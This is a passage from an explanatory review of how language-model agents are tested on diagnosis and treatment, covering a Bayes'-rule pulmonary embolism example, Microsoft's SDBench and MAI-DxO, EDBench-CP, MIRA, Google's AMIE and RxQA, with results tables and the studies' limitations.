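Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Qiu and colleagues warn that when a record lacks key scan findings, or the patient has an unusual form of a disease, the runs can all reach the same wrong diagnosis. In their test on patients with liver cancer, their rules sent every patient to a clinician when the scans were missing. Similarly, five runs of the app could agree that the woman with the headache has a tension headache, because none of them would have the information about the suitcase.

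## Whether a model can choose the right questions and tests

The app didn't ask the woman about her headache, and researchers disagree about how well AI chooses questions and tests in general. Emanuel and colleagues believe it already does this at least as well as physicians, while Sivanathan and colleagues believe models don't notice what information is missing. To find out who is right, researchers have to give the agent a few facts at the start and make it request the rest.

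### When a test is worth ordering

In sequential diagnosis, the agent can ask a question, order a test, or stop and name the disease at each step. Tests cost money and take time, and some are painful or risky. A test is worth ordering only if at least one possible result would change the next decision and the expected benefit of that change outweighs these drawbacks. The agent should stop when no remaining test meets both conditions.

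People programmed computers to diagnose in this way long before language models existed. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) cites a system for kidney disease from 1968 and later ones for pathology and trauma. Some of these performed as well as experts, but experts first had to supply the probabilities linking each finding to each disease, and that work kept the systems from spreading. A language model learns rough versions of those probabilities from its training text, so nobody has to enter them, but they are hard to inspect.

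The underlying calculation is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a disease after a test result. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 55-year-old man who came to a Boston emergency department with a heart rate of 124. For three weeks he had had chest pain that started when he walked and worsened when he breathed in. One possible cause was a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, which can kill within hours. The D-dimer blood test detects fragments of dissolving clots, but many other conditions also raise D-dimer levels.

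Suppose, with round numbers for illustration, that his history puts the chance of an embolism at 10%. Suppose also that D-dimer is raised in 95% of people who have an embolism and in 50% of similar patients who don't. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a true positive by the probability of any positive:

P(embolism | raised D-dimer) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 0.17

Among 1,000 such patients, 100 have an embolism, and 95 of those have a raised D-dimer. So do 450 of the 900 patients without an embolism. Only 95 of the 545 patients with a raised D-dimer (about 17%) therefore have an embolism, so a raised result is weak evidence of the disease. A normal result nearly rules it out, since only five of the 455 patients with a normal D-dimer (about 1.1%) have an embolism.

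The next choice is whether to order a CT angiogram, a scan of the arteries in the chest, which Wu and colleagues price at $281. If the scan never makes a mistake, and finding an embolism is worth *L* dollars, the scan is worth its price when

*p* × *L* > 281

where *p* is the current probability of an embolism. If *L* is $20,000, the agent should scan whenever *p* is above 1.4%. It would scan the man after a raised D-dimer and stop after a normal one. If *L* is $100,000, the threshold falls to about 0.3%, and the agent should scan him whatever the blood test shows. The blood test would then be a waste of $45, because neither result would change the decision. Knowing when to stop therefore takes a judgement about how bad a mistake would be, as well as accurate probabilities.

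The patient's history matters for the same reason. If the chance of an embolism based on his history had been 40%, a normal D-dimer would have lowered it only to about 6%, and the doctor might as well have skipped the D-dimer and ordered the scan. The man's D-dimer was four times the upper limit of normal, and the scan showed clots in every lobe of his lungs. His troponin, the marker of heart damage, was normal both times, so an agent that considered only a heart attack would have stopped too early.

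### Microsoft's benchmark

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine between 2017 and 2025 into a test called the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive. The doctor or AI being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to one final diagnosis.

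A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases a finding only when asked for it. It declines vague requests and doesn't interpret results. At first it answered "Not Available" when someone requested a test that the published case didn't mention. Nori and colleagues saw that people could infer from this reply that they were on the wrong track, so they had the gatekeeper invent a result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, including both real and invented findings. They flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

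A third model grades the final answer from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient would receive much the same care as with the exact diagnosis. Microsoft's own physicians independently graded 112 of the answers and disagreed with the model on five of them, mostly because they found it too strict.

SDBench also estimates the cost of each work-up. It uses the test prices a large American health system published in 2023 and charges $300 per visit. An agent can ask any number of questions in one visit, but returning to questions after ordering a test starts a new one. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system asked more about patients' backgrounds before it chose tests. That is usually good medicine, but SDBench's pricing also rewards it, because all questions asked before the first test fall within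 a single $300 visit.

### A panel of five simulated doctors

Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), uses instructions and software to make an ordinary language model play five doctors in turn. The first lists the three most likely diagnoses, with a probability for each, and revises the list after every finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish those diagnoses. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it. The fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and the fifth checks the panel's work for invalid test names and inconsistencies. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts this step-by-step approach with existing medical AI, which typically examines all the symptoms and results at once.

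The panel commits to a diagnosis when its certainty passes a threshold. This is cruder than the rule in the embolism example, because the certainty needed depends on how dangerous the alternatives are. Being 90% certain of a pulled muscle may be far too little if the other 10% is a torn aorta.

One case shows what the panel adds. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available inside a hospital in its first round and asked about hand sanitiser. The gatekeeper confirmed it, a blood test supported it, and the total cost was $795. A real patient might have denied drinking the sanitiser, but the gatekeeper answers truthfully and in clinical language.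 SDBench therefore tests whether an agent thinks of the right question, but provides little evidence of whether it could get an honest answer.

In the 2025 version, the results were:

| Doctor or AI | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
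| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels with o3, combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With a model as strong as o3, the panel's main benefit was saving money. The single panel cut the cost by about 70% when given a budget, but its gain in accuracy over o3 alone was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 points.

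In the last rows of the table, moving from the budget version to the combined panels costs $4,788 more per case and correctly diagnoses 5.6 more patients per 100, or about $85,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. That may be very good value for a treatable cancer but probably isn't for a disease with no treatment. SDBench doesn't distinguish between the two.

### The physicians' handicap, and the 2026 results

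The 21 physicians in the 2025 comparison practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same text interface as the AI, with no limit on time or tests, and spent about 12 minutes on each case. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI scores cover all 304. The AI tended to do better on those 56, so this difference didn't favour it.

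The ban on outside help mattered more. Nori and colleagues imposed it because the original cases are online and doctors could have searched for the answers. The ban was sensible, but it meant that family doctors had to work through very difficult cases from memory, without being able to refer the patient to a specialist.

The peer-reviewed version, which Science published in October 2026, deals with part of this. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 36% on the journal cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. MAI-DxO was therefore 2.3 times as accurate as the physicians, down from about four times, almost entirely because the physicians did better. A cheaper configuration scored 81% at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

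The 2026 version also adds 325 records of emergency department admissions, which are more typical of hospital work. ICT&health reports that MAI-DxO's accuracy on these was 80.3%, compared with 46.8% for physicians, so rare diseases can't fully explain the physicians' low scores on the journal cases. But the gap was smaller on the emergency cases, about 33 points instead of 47, and I expect it to be smaller still on the routine complaints that make up most clinic work.

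Microsoft still hasn't compared MAI-DxO with specialists or with teams of doctors, who would normally handle the journal cases. It is also unclear how much the panel improves the results. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that the results depend heavily on the underlying model and that the panel adds little on the emergency cases. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the best scores came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A hospital that bought a strong model without the panel might get most of the accuracy but spend more on tests.

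### Chest pain in a real emergency department

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, EDBench-CP, from 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain. The records come from the same Boston hospital database that Hager and colleagues used, but EDBench-CP doesn't restrict the diagnosis. The diagnoses include heart attacks and strained muscles, and the 94 most common cover half of the visits.

The agent starts with the triage record and the patient's history. Hospital staff wrote that history at discharge, when they already knew the answer, so Wu and colleagues used a language model to remove anything a doctor couldn't have known when the patient arrived. The model's output sometimes listed a sentence that revealed the answer as removed when it was still there, and a separate rule-based check had to catch these errors. Because the agent receives the whole history at once, EDBench-CP evaluates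 its choice of questions much less than its choice of examinations and tests.

Physical examination and vital signs are free. An electrocardiogram costs $15, a chest X-ray $33, a blood draw $45 and an ultrasound of the heart $197. The agent must give a diagnosis in its own words after at most 20 steps, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 grades the answer from 1 to 5 against the discharge diagnosis. Wu and colleagues adjusted the grading rules until the scores matched a physician's on average. They also report how often an agent badly misdiagnosed a patient with a condition that needs immediate treatment, such as a heart attack, an embolism or a torn aorta. Of the 400 visits in the main test, 139 involved such a condition.

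All ten models are open ones that a hospital could run itself:

| Model | Average score out of 5 | Median cost of tests | Dangerous conditions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | $105 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | $374 | 24.5% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical) | 3.08 | $420 | 25.9% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 3.03 | $332 | 34.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.98 | $341 | 35.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.97 | $328 | 39.6% |
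| gpt-oss-20b | 2.91 | $425 | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.86 | $419 | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.82 | $389 | 36.0% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 2.73 | $326 | 45.3% |

Even Qwen3.8-27B was right about only half of the patients. It was also by far the cheapest, usually finishing in four steps, but it missed about 42 of the 139 dangerous conditions, compared with 34 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That difference could be chance. Still, an agent that stops early saves money on every patient but misses dangerous conditions in the few who needed one more test.

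A wrong diagnosis can come from ordering the wrong tests or from misreading the right ones. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues also tested each model with only the opening information, and then with the complete record. When they chose their own tests, most models achieved between two-fifths and four-fifths of the improvement that the complete record made possible over the opening information alone. In 45% of the failed cases, the model also failed with the complete record, so better test ordering alone wouldn't have corrected the diagnosis. In most of the others, the choice of tests probably caused the failure.

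The agents typically erred by relying on a single result. In the heart attacks they missed, they checked about one of the three available troponin results, although troponin can take hours to rise. They also missed pulmonary embolisms like the 55-year-old man's because they didn't order a CT angiogram once a heart attack seemed unlikely.

Four emergency physicians from Hangzhou worked through the same visits. Wu and colleagues discarded careless submissions, leaving 307 visits. On these, the physicians averaged 2.70, missed 33.6% of the dangerous conditions and spent $613, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 3.41 and missed 24.8%. But the physicians were reading machine-translated American records in an unfamiliar program, and each saw different patients. Individual physicians missed between 25.6% and 50% of the dangerous conditions, so their average is weak evidence about emergency doctors in general.

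### Tests that nobody ordered

Like the Mount Sinai test, EDBench-CP has results only for tests that the patient's real doctors ordered. Wu and colleagues admit that this is a flaw. If an agent reasonably requests another troponin test that the doctors never ordered, the benchmark reports that no result exists, still charges the agent for the test and gives it no credit for the request.

The reply also shows which tests the doctors did not order. Only 1,687 of the 9,302 visits include a CT angiogram of the chest, and 290 patients had an embolism as their main diagnosis. If doctors found nearly all of those embolisms with that scan, a patient without a scan almost certainly has some other diagnosis in the record. An agent that requests the scan and finds there isn't one therefore learns nearly as much as it would from a normal result. In a real hospital, it could get that information only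 by having the patient scanned.

The two effects pull the scores in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger. Some models did not use the hint at all. When Hulu-Med ran out of steps, it had used two-thirds of them to reorder the same missing test, most often the CT angiogram. Li, Li and Li (2026) make the related point in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations* that when a model stops depends on the simulator's replies and the evaluation's rules as well as on the model. A hospital computer that offered to book the scan might have immediately stopped Hulu-Med from repeating the order.

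The original doctors may also have been wrong. Suppose they missed a small embolism and sent the patient home with a diagnosis of muscle pain. An agent that suspected the embolism would find no scan to confirm it and would lose marks for naming it.

When an agent orders a test the patient never had, Microsoft's gatekeeper invents a result instead of replying "no result." The agent is therefore not restricted to the tests the original doctors ordered, as it is when real records are replayed, but some of its evidence is fictional. The invented findings come from a model that has been given the diagnosis. Physicians can judge whether a finding is plausible, but they can't check whether the patient's scan would really have been normal, because it never took place.

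### What rare puzzles leave out

The results support Emanuel and colleagues on one point, that a strong model with suitable instructions can choose tests for a difficult simulated patient, and reach the diagnosis, more reliably than a generalist working alone. EDBench-CP doesn't contradict this, because it didn't test the strongest commercial models, but it shows that an agent can look efficient while missing dangerous disease. The evidence about asking questions is weaker, because one benchmark supplies truthful answers on request and the other supplies the history in advance.

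Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the journal cases also leave out healthy people and those with harmless conditions, so they couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would raise a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, a positive test result is less likely to be correct where the disease is rarer. If a test is positive in 95% of people with a rare disease and in 5% of people without it, a positive result means an 83% chance of disease among puzzle cases where one patient in five has it. In a clinic where one patient in 1,000 has it, the chance is about 2%. An agent that had learned to expect the rare disease would send many healthy people for biopsies.

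SDBench's prices wouldn't fully discourage this, because they include the cost of a biopsy but not the pain, the risk of bleeding or a week of waiting for the result. EDBench-CP is closer to ordinary practice, and its most common diagnosis is "chest pain", which usually means that doctors excluded the dangerous causes and found no other. But all its patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital. Neither benchmark includes patients whom a doctor would examine, reassure and send home without tests.

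## Whether a model can carry a case through to treatment

Microsoft's benchmark and EDBench-CP both end once the agent gives a diagnosis. An agent that diagnoses well could still choose the wrong drug, dose or operation, or misjudge whether the patient needs a hospital bed. On 17 June 2026, Nature published papers on two systems that continue to treatment. MIRA works up emergency patients in a simulated hospital, treats them and decides whether to admit them. A new version of Google's AMIE sees the same outpatients three times and adjusts their treatment between visits.

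### MIRA's simulated hospital

Jakob Kather's team in Dresden built MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. MIRA works inside a simulated electronic health record, the software hospital staff use to keep patient data and place orders. According to EKFZ for Digital Health, the centre where Kather works, MIRA has 11 tools and more than 85,000 possible actions, covering laboratory tests, scans, prescriptions, procedures and admission.

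Most of those actions are presumably entries in standard medical catalogues, since Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* lists catalogues of drugs, laboratory tests and medical terms among the standards MIRA uses. An agent that has to pick a catalogue entry can't write "give an antibiotic", so its decisions are easier to check. Such a long list of options also gives the agent fewer hints about the right choice than the short list in the Mount Sinai test.

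The team used more than 500 real emergency cases from the same Boston database that Hager and colleagues used. Each patient had one of eight kinds of disease, including appendicitis, pancreatitis, pancreatic cancer, pneumonia and urinary tract infection. A second language model played the patient for at most 20 turns, answering MIRA's questions from the history in that patient's record. MIRA also requested examination findings, ordered tests, interpreted the results and wrote a treatment plan. For a patient with appendicitis, a complete run might end with MIRA booking an operation, prescribing painkillers and admitting the patient.

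A careless answer from the simulated patient could give away the diagnosis. Topol reports that the team found no such leaks in 933 cases. If leaks happen at random, their true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3%, which is far too low to explain MIRA's scores. The team also tried 880 prompts designed to cause errors, and simulated difficult patients who spoke no English, were very anxious or paranoid, or refused to accept their diagnosis. MIRA did about as well with these patients as with the others.

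### From diagnosis to surgery

Over all the cases, MIRA's diagnosis matched the one in the database 88.9% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Physicians also worked through 311 of the cases with the same tools. Topol gives these results for MIRA and the specialists:

| Measure | MIRA | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, all 311 cases | 87.8% | 78.1% |
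| Correct diagnosis, appendicitis | 100% | 88% |
| Correct diagnosis, pancreatitis | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Procedures correctly ordered | 53.5% | 38.3% |

Accounts differ on how many physicians took part. Topol and The Decoder attribute the 78.1% to four specialists, and The Decoder adds that a mixed team of specialists and residents (doctors still in training) scored 71.1%. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), attributes the 78.1% to six physicians. In a group of four, one specialist who was 20 points less accurate than the other three would lower the average by five points, about half of MIRA's lead. The physicians also worked in the German emergency system, while the patients and the recorded decisions were American.

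MIRA's lead came mostly from diseases with clear test results, as Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, a collection of comments from outside scientists. Over the full set of cases, MIRA correctly diagnosed 98.6% of patients with appendicitis but only 72.4% of those with pneumonia and 77.6% of those with urinary tract infections. The doctors also did worst on those two infections, and the gap between them and MIRA was smallest there. Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, also did badly on pneumonia in Bao and colleagues' test, so the disease may be hard to identify from this database.

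Xing also notes that MIRA ordered about twice as many blood tests as the doctors, so it may have been more accurate because it had more information. But the doctors could have ordered the same tests. MIRA also ordered substantially fewer scans, and replacing scans with blood tests is often worthwhile because blood tests are cheap and carry little risk. In a real emergency department, though, extra blood tests take up nurses' time and increase the chance of a false alarm.

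The score for procedures is much lower than the score for diagnosis, and wrong diagnoses explain only some of the shortfall. If the patients MIRA misdiagnosed needed procedures as often as the rest, they would account for about a quarter of it at most. The marking may also explain some of it. Julie Jacko of the University of Edinburgh told the Science Media Centre that several of the measures reward MIRA for repeating what the original doctors did, whether or not it was the best care. Suppose the Boston surgeons treated one patient's appendicitis with antibiotics and waited weeks to take out another's gallbladder. An agent that recommended immediate surgery for both would lose marks, though many surgeons would agree with it. The team marked the specialists the same way, so the marking doesn't explain why MIRA beat them, but it makes it hard to say how good 53.5% is.

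MIRA did much better with medicines. All but one of the 468 it ordered (99.8%) suited the patient's condition and were safe given allergies, other drugs and kidney function. The Decoder reports that specialists who didn't know whether MIRA or a person had made the recommendations found no dangerous interactions and no risky painkillers. Topol adds that MIRA's care matched guidelines 35% better than the specialists' did, especially in intravenous fluids and pain relief. However, the 99.8% figure covers only the drugs MIRA ordered, not those it should have ordered but didn't. Such omissions matter because they made up most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' NOHARM test.

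MIRA didn't send home anyone who needed a hospital bed, but it also admitted more patients than the physicians did, which made it less likely to miss someone. Topol attributes the extra admissions to MIRA's lack of financial incentives. These admissions may be good for the patients involved, but in a full hospital an unnecessary admission takes a bed from another patient.

Kather's team accepts that a "small but non-zero" share of patients got care that departed from best practice. The team also can't rule out that OpenAI's models had already seen the Boston records in training, because researchers can download the database. That would have given MIRA an advantage over the doctors, and The Decoder explains that its scores would then be an upper limit on how well it could do with new patients.

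### How AMIE plans treatment

In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) gave AMIE one agent to talk to the patient and another to plan the care, because a patient in a chat expects a reply within seconds and a careful treatment plan takes longer. The system runs on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Google trained the dialogue agent further on medical conversations, many of them simulated consultations over several visits. Before each reply, the agent decides what to ask or explain next, drafts a message and revises it against a list of criteria. It also keeps notes from one visit to the next, containing a summary of the patient, the differential diagnosis and the current plan.

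The planning agent has a library of 627 documents. Most are NICE guidelines, and the rest come from BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for doctors. The library is about five times what Gemini can take in at once, so the agent writes up to five search queries, and software compares them with each document's title and short summary. The search returns about six documents on average, often 30 to 50 pages long. It returns them whole, so the model gets each recommendation with the exceptions and tables around it. For a patient with heart failure and kidney disease, the agent can read the guidelines for both conditions together.

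While the search runs, the model writes four draft plans without seeing any guidelines, so the drafts come from what it learned in training. The guidelines only influence the final step, when the model reads them and merges the drafts into one plan. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) explain in the Nature version of *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* that drafting during the search saves time and that the drafts often cover complementary options. The whole process takes about 80 seconds.

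The plan has to follow a fixed format. The model first analyses the patient, then sets goals, then lists each step with a reference to a guideline where it has one. Software limits the references the model can write, which should stop it from citing a guideline that doesn't exist. It could still cite a real guideline that doesn't support the step.

In one example, AMIE wrote a plan for Gurmeet, an invented patient with headaches who may have a phaeochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour that releases hormones such as adrenaline. AMIE recommended measuring the blood pressure in both arms and testing blood and urine for the substances these hormones break down into. It suggested a scan if those tests pointed to a tumour, and a referral to a surgeon and a hormone specialist if the diagnosis was confirmed. In the peer-review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), a referee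 for Nature pointed out that the plan left out genetic testing and didn't consider whether the patient's blood pressure was already dangerously high. The Google team accepted both points.

### Three visits with the same patient

To test AMIE, Palepu and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios about 50 conditions, including high blood pressure and Parkinson's disease. Each condition had two scenarios, one of them harder because the patient gave inconsistent information or had several illnesses. Twenty-one patient actors played the scenarios by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India. Each scenario had three visits, usually held about two days apart, though weeks or months might pass between them in the story. Both AMIE and the physicians could search the guideline library.

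After each visit, AMIE and the physicians filled in a form with their diagnoses, tests and treatments. Specialists rated the forms and transcripts without knowing whose they were. In the 2025 preprint, one specialist rated each case, and the reported share of appropriate plans at the first visit was 88% for AMIE and 74% for physicians. For the Nature version, three specialists rated each case, and the figures became 95% and 72%. The table gives the later results, with AMIE first in each pair:

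| Specialists' judgement | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95% v 72% | 96% v 80% | 98% v 81% |
| Plan free of significant error | 96% v 90% | 96% v 91% | 98% v 89% |
| Appropriate tests recommended | 83% v 72% | 94% v 75% | 92% v 79% |
| Appropriate treatments recommended | 87% v 66% | 90% v 62% | 94% v 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% v 62% | 95% v 65% | 95% v 67% |
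| Treatments in line with guidelines | 91% v 78% | 93% v 75% | 97% v 79% |
| Applicable guidelines chosen | 91% v 87% | 92% v 94% | 91% v 92% |

The physicians chose suitable guidelines about as often as AMIE did, but their treatments were less often in line with the guidelines. AMIE was therefore better at turning a guideline into a plan. In the preprint, where each case was rated only once, AMIE also appeared to choose better guidelines at the first visit, but that difference disappeared when more specialists rated the cases.

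A referee's question also exposed a mistake in the preprint's statistics. The preprint reported that AMIE was significantly better at recommending follow-up, with 100% against 98%, but it is implausible that so small a difference would be significant in 100 cases. A software error had affected five of the 45 comparisons, and the team corrected them. In the press coverage, Topol mistakenly gives AMIE's agreement with guidelines at the third visit as 100%, against 86% for the physicians. In the Nature results, those are the percentages of treatment plans that cite a guideline, and the figures for agreement are 97% and 79%.

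Jacko thinks many of AMIE's gains were in how precise and complete the plans were, more than in whether they were clinically correct. The table partly supports this. The physicians trailed by about 30 points on precision but by only five to nine on significant errors. However, they also trailed by more than 20 points on appropriate treatment, which is harder to attribute to precision alone. Vagueness could still account for some of that gap, because it is hard to judge a treatment appropriate without knowing which drug it is. In a case Topol describes, the physician wrote to give an antibiotic, while AMIE specified 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day for seven days and a check for penicillin allergy. A physician using a hospital's ordering software would have had to choose the drug and dose, so the free-text form probably made the physicians look less capable than they are.

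In a separate set of ratings, specialists and patient actors judged ten features of managing a patient, such as explaining the options and adjusting the plan. About half of the comparisons between AMIE and the physicians were ties. AMIE was typically ahead in 42% of comparisons and the physicians in 8%. The rubric was new, and the team acknowledges that nobody has validated it elsewhere.

Testing AMIE over three visits is a clear advance on the Mount Sinai test, which tested only the next step. But the scenario scripted how the illness would develop, how the patient would respond to treatment and what later tests would show. If AMIE had prescribed the wrong drug at the first visit, the patient would presumably still have arrived at the second in the scripted condition. The study therefore measured whether AMIE could update a plan when given new information, but not whether it would notice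 and repair harm from its own mistake.

### The medication test

Google also built RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote them from American drug labels and the British National Formulary, the standard British guide to prescribing. The team kept only questions that the model answered correctly when given the drug information and wrongly without it. Pharmacists then revised the questions, chose the correct answers and rated the difficulty. Three primary care physicians in each country answered the questions, first from memory and then with the relevant drug information.

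| Questions | AMIE from memory | Physicians from memory | AMIE with drug information | Physicians with drug information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (282) | 52.8% | 46.5% | 73.8% | 67.4% |
| Harder (318) | 50.6% | 41.5% | 57.9% | 47.8% |

Only the differences on the harder questions are statistically significant. No score was very high, even with only four options per question. The drug information raised both scores by about 21 points on the easier questions but by only six or seven on the harder ones. A harder question often combines several illnesses or drugs, and a model that finds the right page still has to work out how to weigh them.

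These scores aren't a good guide to how often AMIE or a doctor would prescribe wrongly. Palepu and colleagues say that their filter probably made the questions harder than normal practice, where pharmacists also check prescriptions. Some questions test recall of a drug label more than the ability to make a treatment decision. In the published example, a 68-year-old woman has hives, swelling and low blood pressure after a bee sting, and the question asks for the right dose of diphenhydramine, an antihistamine. She most urgently needs adrenaline, which isn't one of the options.

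One referee worried that a Gemini model had written the questions for a test of AMIE, which is itself built on Gemini. The team replied that a filter had removed every question the model could already answer from memory, and that other companies' models also did well. Both replies are convincing, and the filter, if anything, should have made the test harder for AMIE.

### Newer models need less help

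Another referee asked whether AMIE's skill came from its agents and medical training or just from the underlying model. To find out, Liévin and colleagues reran the 100 scenarios without any people. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model than the one AMIE uses, played the patients and graded the visits. The table shows the share of 300 visits that Gemini 2.5 Flash rated favourably. A model "alone" had only a basic prompt, and AMIE as tested combined the older model, medical training and the agents.

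| Measure | Gemini 1.5 Flash alone | Gemini 1.5 Flash with the agents | AMIE as tested | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash with the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about family history | 64.3% | 84.7% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Monitors and adjusts the plan | 67.0% | 82.3% | 73.0% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Leading diagnosis close to the right one | 87.7% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
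| Management plan appropriate | 77.7% | 79.0% | 72.3% | 95.0% | 93.7% |

The agents raised the older model's score on family history by 20 points and the newer model's by less than two. Gemini 2.5 Flash with only a basic prompt scored higher than AMIE on every measure. AMIE's management plans scored below those of the older model without the medical training. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that this training made some things worse, but they kept it because it improved the interviews, and the patient actors had to talk to AMIE over three visits.

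Gemini 2.5 Flash may have rated itself too highly, because language models tend to favor their own writing, and a model that already scores 95% has little room to improve. The simulation also left out every question about guidelines, where the planning agent should help most. Retrieving guidelines improved the older model's plans in a separate test on 20 other scenarios. The newer model clearly needs less help with interviewing, but it is still unknown whether it also needs less help with reading guidelines.

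The medication test gives a similar result. On the questions from American labels, GPT-5 scored 71.7% from memory, almost the same as AMIE's 72.0% with the labels. When rebuilt on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, AMIE scored 76.3% with the labels, compared with 74.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. However, AMIE had the harder task because it had to find the right label itself, while the other models were given it.

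After seeing these results, Liévin and colleagues toned down their claims about the agents and training, and they now regard their testing method as the lasting contribution. They also stress that they did the study in November 2024 with the best base model then available to them. The Decoder points out that Kather's team published no comparable analysis of MIRA, but that MIRA's connection to the hospital record would remain useful with a stronger model. A hospital could probably buy a general-purpose model instead of one trained specially for medicine, but it would still have to connect that model to its own records and ordering software.

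### Tidy cases and text-only patients

Dominic Oliver, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that both systems were tested on a narrow range of illness. That is a serious limit for MIRA, whose patients all had one of eight kinds of disease. An agent could do well on those and still fail with a patient whose symptoms fit none of them. The objection applies less to AMIE, whose scenarios covered 50 conditions, although each scenario had one definite diagnosis.

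Oliver and Topol both object that the systems handle only text, which leaves out tone of voice, body language and the images themselves. Palepu and colleagues reply that a video consultation would have made it much harder to hide from the actors and specialists whether AMIE or a doctor was responding. That is a good reason to use text in an experiment, but it doesn't help establish how either system would cope with a patient too confused or breathless to type.

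The cases were also tidier than real ones, and Sivanathan and colleagues make the same objection to simulated hospitals. AMIE's harder scenarios partly address this objection. Kather's team acknowledges that its simulated patients probably gave more structured answers than real people do in an emergency department. Xing adds that in an earlier study with real patients, doctors wrote more practical and cheaper plans than AMIE did.

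The first Nature referee, a physician, was more worried about the doctors AMIE had beaten. Google gave the referees two full sets of conversations, and in one of them the study doctor diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis without asking enough questions. The referee showed the transcript to other physicians, who agreed that it was a poor baseline. Google replied that it had picked the two scenarios to show strengths and weaknesses on both sides, and that doctors vary in real clinics too. Doctors do vary, but if many of the 21 in the study worked carelessly in an unfamiliar chat program, AMIE's lead would be smaller in an ordinary clinic. The study doctors also normally practise outside Britain, and the test used British guidelines, though they had unlimited time to consult these after each conversation. They could also reread the earlier chats, and the short gap between visits probably helped them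 remember the patient.

The same referee tried AMIE and found that it was slow and asked so many undirected questions that it seemed more like a medical student than a doctor. Google blamed the delays on shared servers and pointed out that the specialists and actors had preferred AMIE's conversations.

The referee also found a fault in AMIE's working notes. For a patient taking an antidepressant, AMIE reasoned that it should warn about symptoms of heart attack and stroke, which were irrelevant to the case. The warning didn't reach the final plan. When the referee asked how often such errors occur, the team said clinicians would have to read more than 1,200 long records of the system's reasoning to find out, and left that to future work. Even a sample of 100 would have given a rough answer and helped to show whether AMIE's good plans come from sound reasoning.

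Outsiders can check MIRA more easily than AMIE, because MIRA's code is public. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre told the Science Media Centre that AMIE's results can't ultimately be relied on while other researchers can't access the system. Google has since agreed to release all 120 scenarios, including 20 it used for development, and has published the American half of the medication test. Other researchers can therefore run their own models on the same cases, though they still can't run AMIE.

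### A whole shift in the emergency department

MIRA and AMIE handle one patient at a time, and the patient's condition doesn't worsen in the meantime. An emergency doctor may have a dozen patients, and one who arrived an hour ago with a mild fever may now be in danger. In *Asclepius*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole shifts like this with a program called the Clinical Environment Simulator.

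Twelve patients arrive over a simulated shift of several hours. Their vital signs change, test results take time to come back, and beds and staff are limited. Some deteriorate at a point the agent can't foresee. GPT-4.1 then compares the agent's actions with an expert reference for each patient and gives scores from 1 to 5. Critical actions are the urgent tests and treatments a patient needs, and disposition is where the patient goes next, such as home or a ward.

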